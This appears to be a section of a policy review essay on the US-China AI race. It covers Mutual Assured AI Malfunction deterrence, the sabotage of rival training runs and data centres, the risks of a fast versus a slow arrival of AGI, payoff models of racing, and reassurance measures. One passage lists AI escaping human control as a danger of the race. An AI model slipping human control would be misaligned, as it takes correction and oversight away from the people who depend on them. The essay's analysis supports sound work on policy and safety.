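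### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by secretly degrading its training runs and go as far as missile strikes on its data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this position.

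The argument holds only if the trailing state expects a disastrous loss of power, it is willing and able to attack, and the leader holds back as a result. If each of these conditions independently had a 60 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 22 percent.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, questions whether a trailing state would expect such a loss. It argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not bring supremacy. Supremacy would depend on the gap in capabilities, so China would be unlikely to lose its independence if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. But an intelligence explosion could turn a small early lead into a large one, and China could not be sure in advance that it would keep up.

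*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives three reasons to doubt that a threat to attack a rival's AI programme is believable. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

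Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered criticisms of this kind in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that cyberattacks and insiders could disrupt the most dangerous projects, so a saboteur would not need to destroy a whole industry. They also argued that states could treat fully automated AI research as the point at which to act, and that spies could learn a lot about how close a rival was to it. They added that nuclear deterrence has also worked without exact thresholds.

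The reply about cyberattacks is good, but it doesn't show that the damage would last. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so they can restart a spoiled run. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran's uranium enrichment recovered. The proposed threshold is also unclear. Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code, and research will not go from heavily to fully automated on a single day.

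Deterring the saboteur is difficult too. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might welcome an exchange of attacks on each other's AI, because the leader would lose more. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind, and its rival might not believe it would go that far over a damaged data centre. The leader would also have to identify the attacker, and a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment.

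Sabotage could still slow a race without stopping it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that attacks, or the threat of them, can keep a leader from rushing ahead and make a large advantage harder to get. They accept that the leader's defences would also improve. Their claim is more plausible than MAIM because it requires only that sabotage hinder the leader.

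### Whether a fast arrival would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in work with colleagues that a quick and fairly open transition to AGI would be safer than a slow one. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but not how close their rivals are, and that faster progress would shorten this period. Her precedent is the early nuclear era from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

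She also expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding once it exists. It could simulate how a blockade might escalate or how sanctions might hurt the country imposing them. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of an action.

Her conclusion depends on governments being able to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if methods stay secret. She acknowledges that states can hide code, and that a country that opened up while its rival did not could put itself at a disadvantage. The nuclear precedent also partly counts against her conclusion, because most of those crises came after both countries had the bomb, and its arrival did not settle what each side could do or would risk.

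Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the pace itself is the danger, because competition at this speed makes companies cut corners. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months before release. In the same collection, he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

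Brundage argues that Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, new doctrines and contacts between the two militaries. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, leaving no time for any of this. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other too quickly for people to stop the escalation, much as automated trading helped to drive down stock prices within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010.

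Their disagreement depends partly on how quickly governments learn what their rivals have. Suppose a government's information is six months old. If its rival's capability doubles every two years, the true level is 19 percent higher than the government thinks. If it doubles every four months, the true level is 2.8 times as high, and the government would need information only one month old to keep the error at 19 percent. Openness would have to improve as fast as AI did, and competition gives companies and governments more to hide. Brundage has the stronger case unless states first agree on ways to check each other's progress.

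Mueller thinks the rate of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies would take more than a few years to absorb it. But a government that wrongly thought its rival was a month away from AGI could still attack. He is fairly optimistic that deterrence would hold, because leaders usually avoid large risks when they recognise them. The weakness of this argument is that leaders have often failed to recognise such risks, as Germany's did in 1914.

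### Models of a race

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, uses game theory to model the United States and China each choosing whether to develop AGI as fast as possible or cooperate in managing the risks. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. According to RAND's summary, the AGI race could, but need not, take this form.

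A simple example shows what this depends on. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 in total. If both countries hold back, they get 50 each. A country that races alone gets 90 and leaves its rival 10, with a 20 percent chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. If both race, they split the gains equally, but the chance of an accident is 40 percent. A country can then expect:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
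|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 50 | 8 |
| It races | 72 | 30 |

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 30 each instead of the 50 they would get by cooperating. If the chance of an accident in a one-sided race were above 44 percent, each country would do better to cooperate, provided it trusted the other to do so. Sabotage could have a similar effect. If successful sabotage left a lone racer with only 10, a success rate of about 35 percent would be enough to make racing alone unattractive.

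*Against racing to AGI* uses a payoff matrix in which a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, because a faster race makes losing control of AI more likely. The payoffs reflect the authors' own view of the risks, so the matrix is not evidence of how governments see them.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. People who want the United States to race usually say that superintelligence would give the winner overwhelming power. If China's leaders believed this, they would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. Otherwise, they would probably not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. China might still hold off from attacking because it expected to win, but that would require a very close and dangerous race.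 Tighter security could add to the danger by concentrating a project in a few places that a single attack could destroy.

This argument is persuasive against a race whose only purpose is to beat China, but it is weaker against the actual competition, because companies are also developing AI to make money and might continue even if neither government wanted to race.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the players who were falling behind regularly went to war. That result is hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. But players in such a game suffer no real harm from going to war. They also usually know that superintelligence is coming and that losing the race would be disastrous, while real leaders would be unsure of both.

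Rendall and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI*, list three dangers of an AI race: the United States could lose it, it could provoke a war, or AI could escape human control. They think leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control of AI. American talk of a race could start one by convincing China that it has to compete.

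### Which reassurances might work

A leading country could try to lower the pressure to attack by promising not to abuse its power. But Patell and Guest warn that explosive growth would weaken any financial penalty for breaking the promise. If a government deposited a tenth of its country's yearly output as a bond, and output then doubled every year, the bond would be worth only 0.3 percent of yearly output after five years.

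Partial reassurance could still help. Suppose that China's leaders see a 60 percent chance that AI could give a country decisive power, a 70 percent chance that, if it did, the country would be the United States, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use that power against China. The combined risk would be 21 percent. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 30 percent, the combined risk would fall to about 13 percent. In the earlier bargaining example, a state had to see at least a 41 percent chance of a sudden shift before it would start even a war with fairly low losses. A lower risk would be enough to justify covert sabotage, so reassurance is more likely to prevent wars than to prevent hacking.

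Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits are continuous and the giver can withdraw them if the recipient behaves badly. A steady supply of AI services or joint research would therefore reassure China more than a single large concession. Developing AI with allies might also help if China thought they would restrain the United States. Leaving American data centres open to attack, so that China could punish a broken promise, is less attractive because it would invite sabotage and the companies that own most of the data centres would have to agree.

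A leader has to choose between protecting its AI from attack and leaving it vulnerable, but some protective measures threaten nobody. Spare capacity, backups and better ways to identify attackers would make sabotage less useful without giving the leader much new offensive power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a strategy around this kind of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They aim to avoid a disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter fast-changing AI weapons, though a rival might find these countermeasures more threatening than backups.

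Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under human control. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. AI safety research could help both countries even if neither trusted the other's promises. Some of it might also make a rival's AI more useful, so governments would have to choose what to share.
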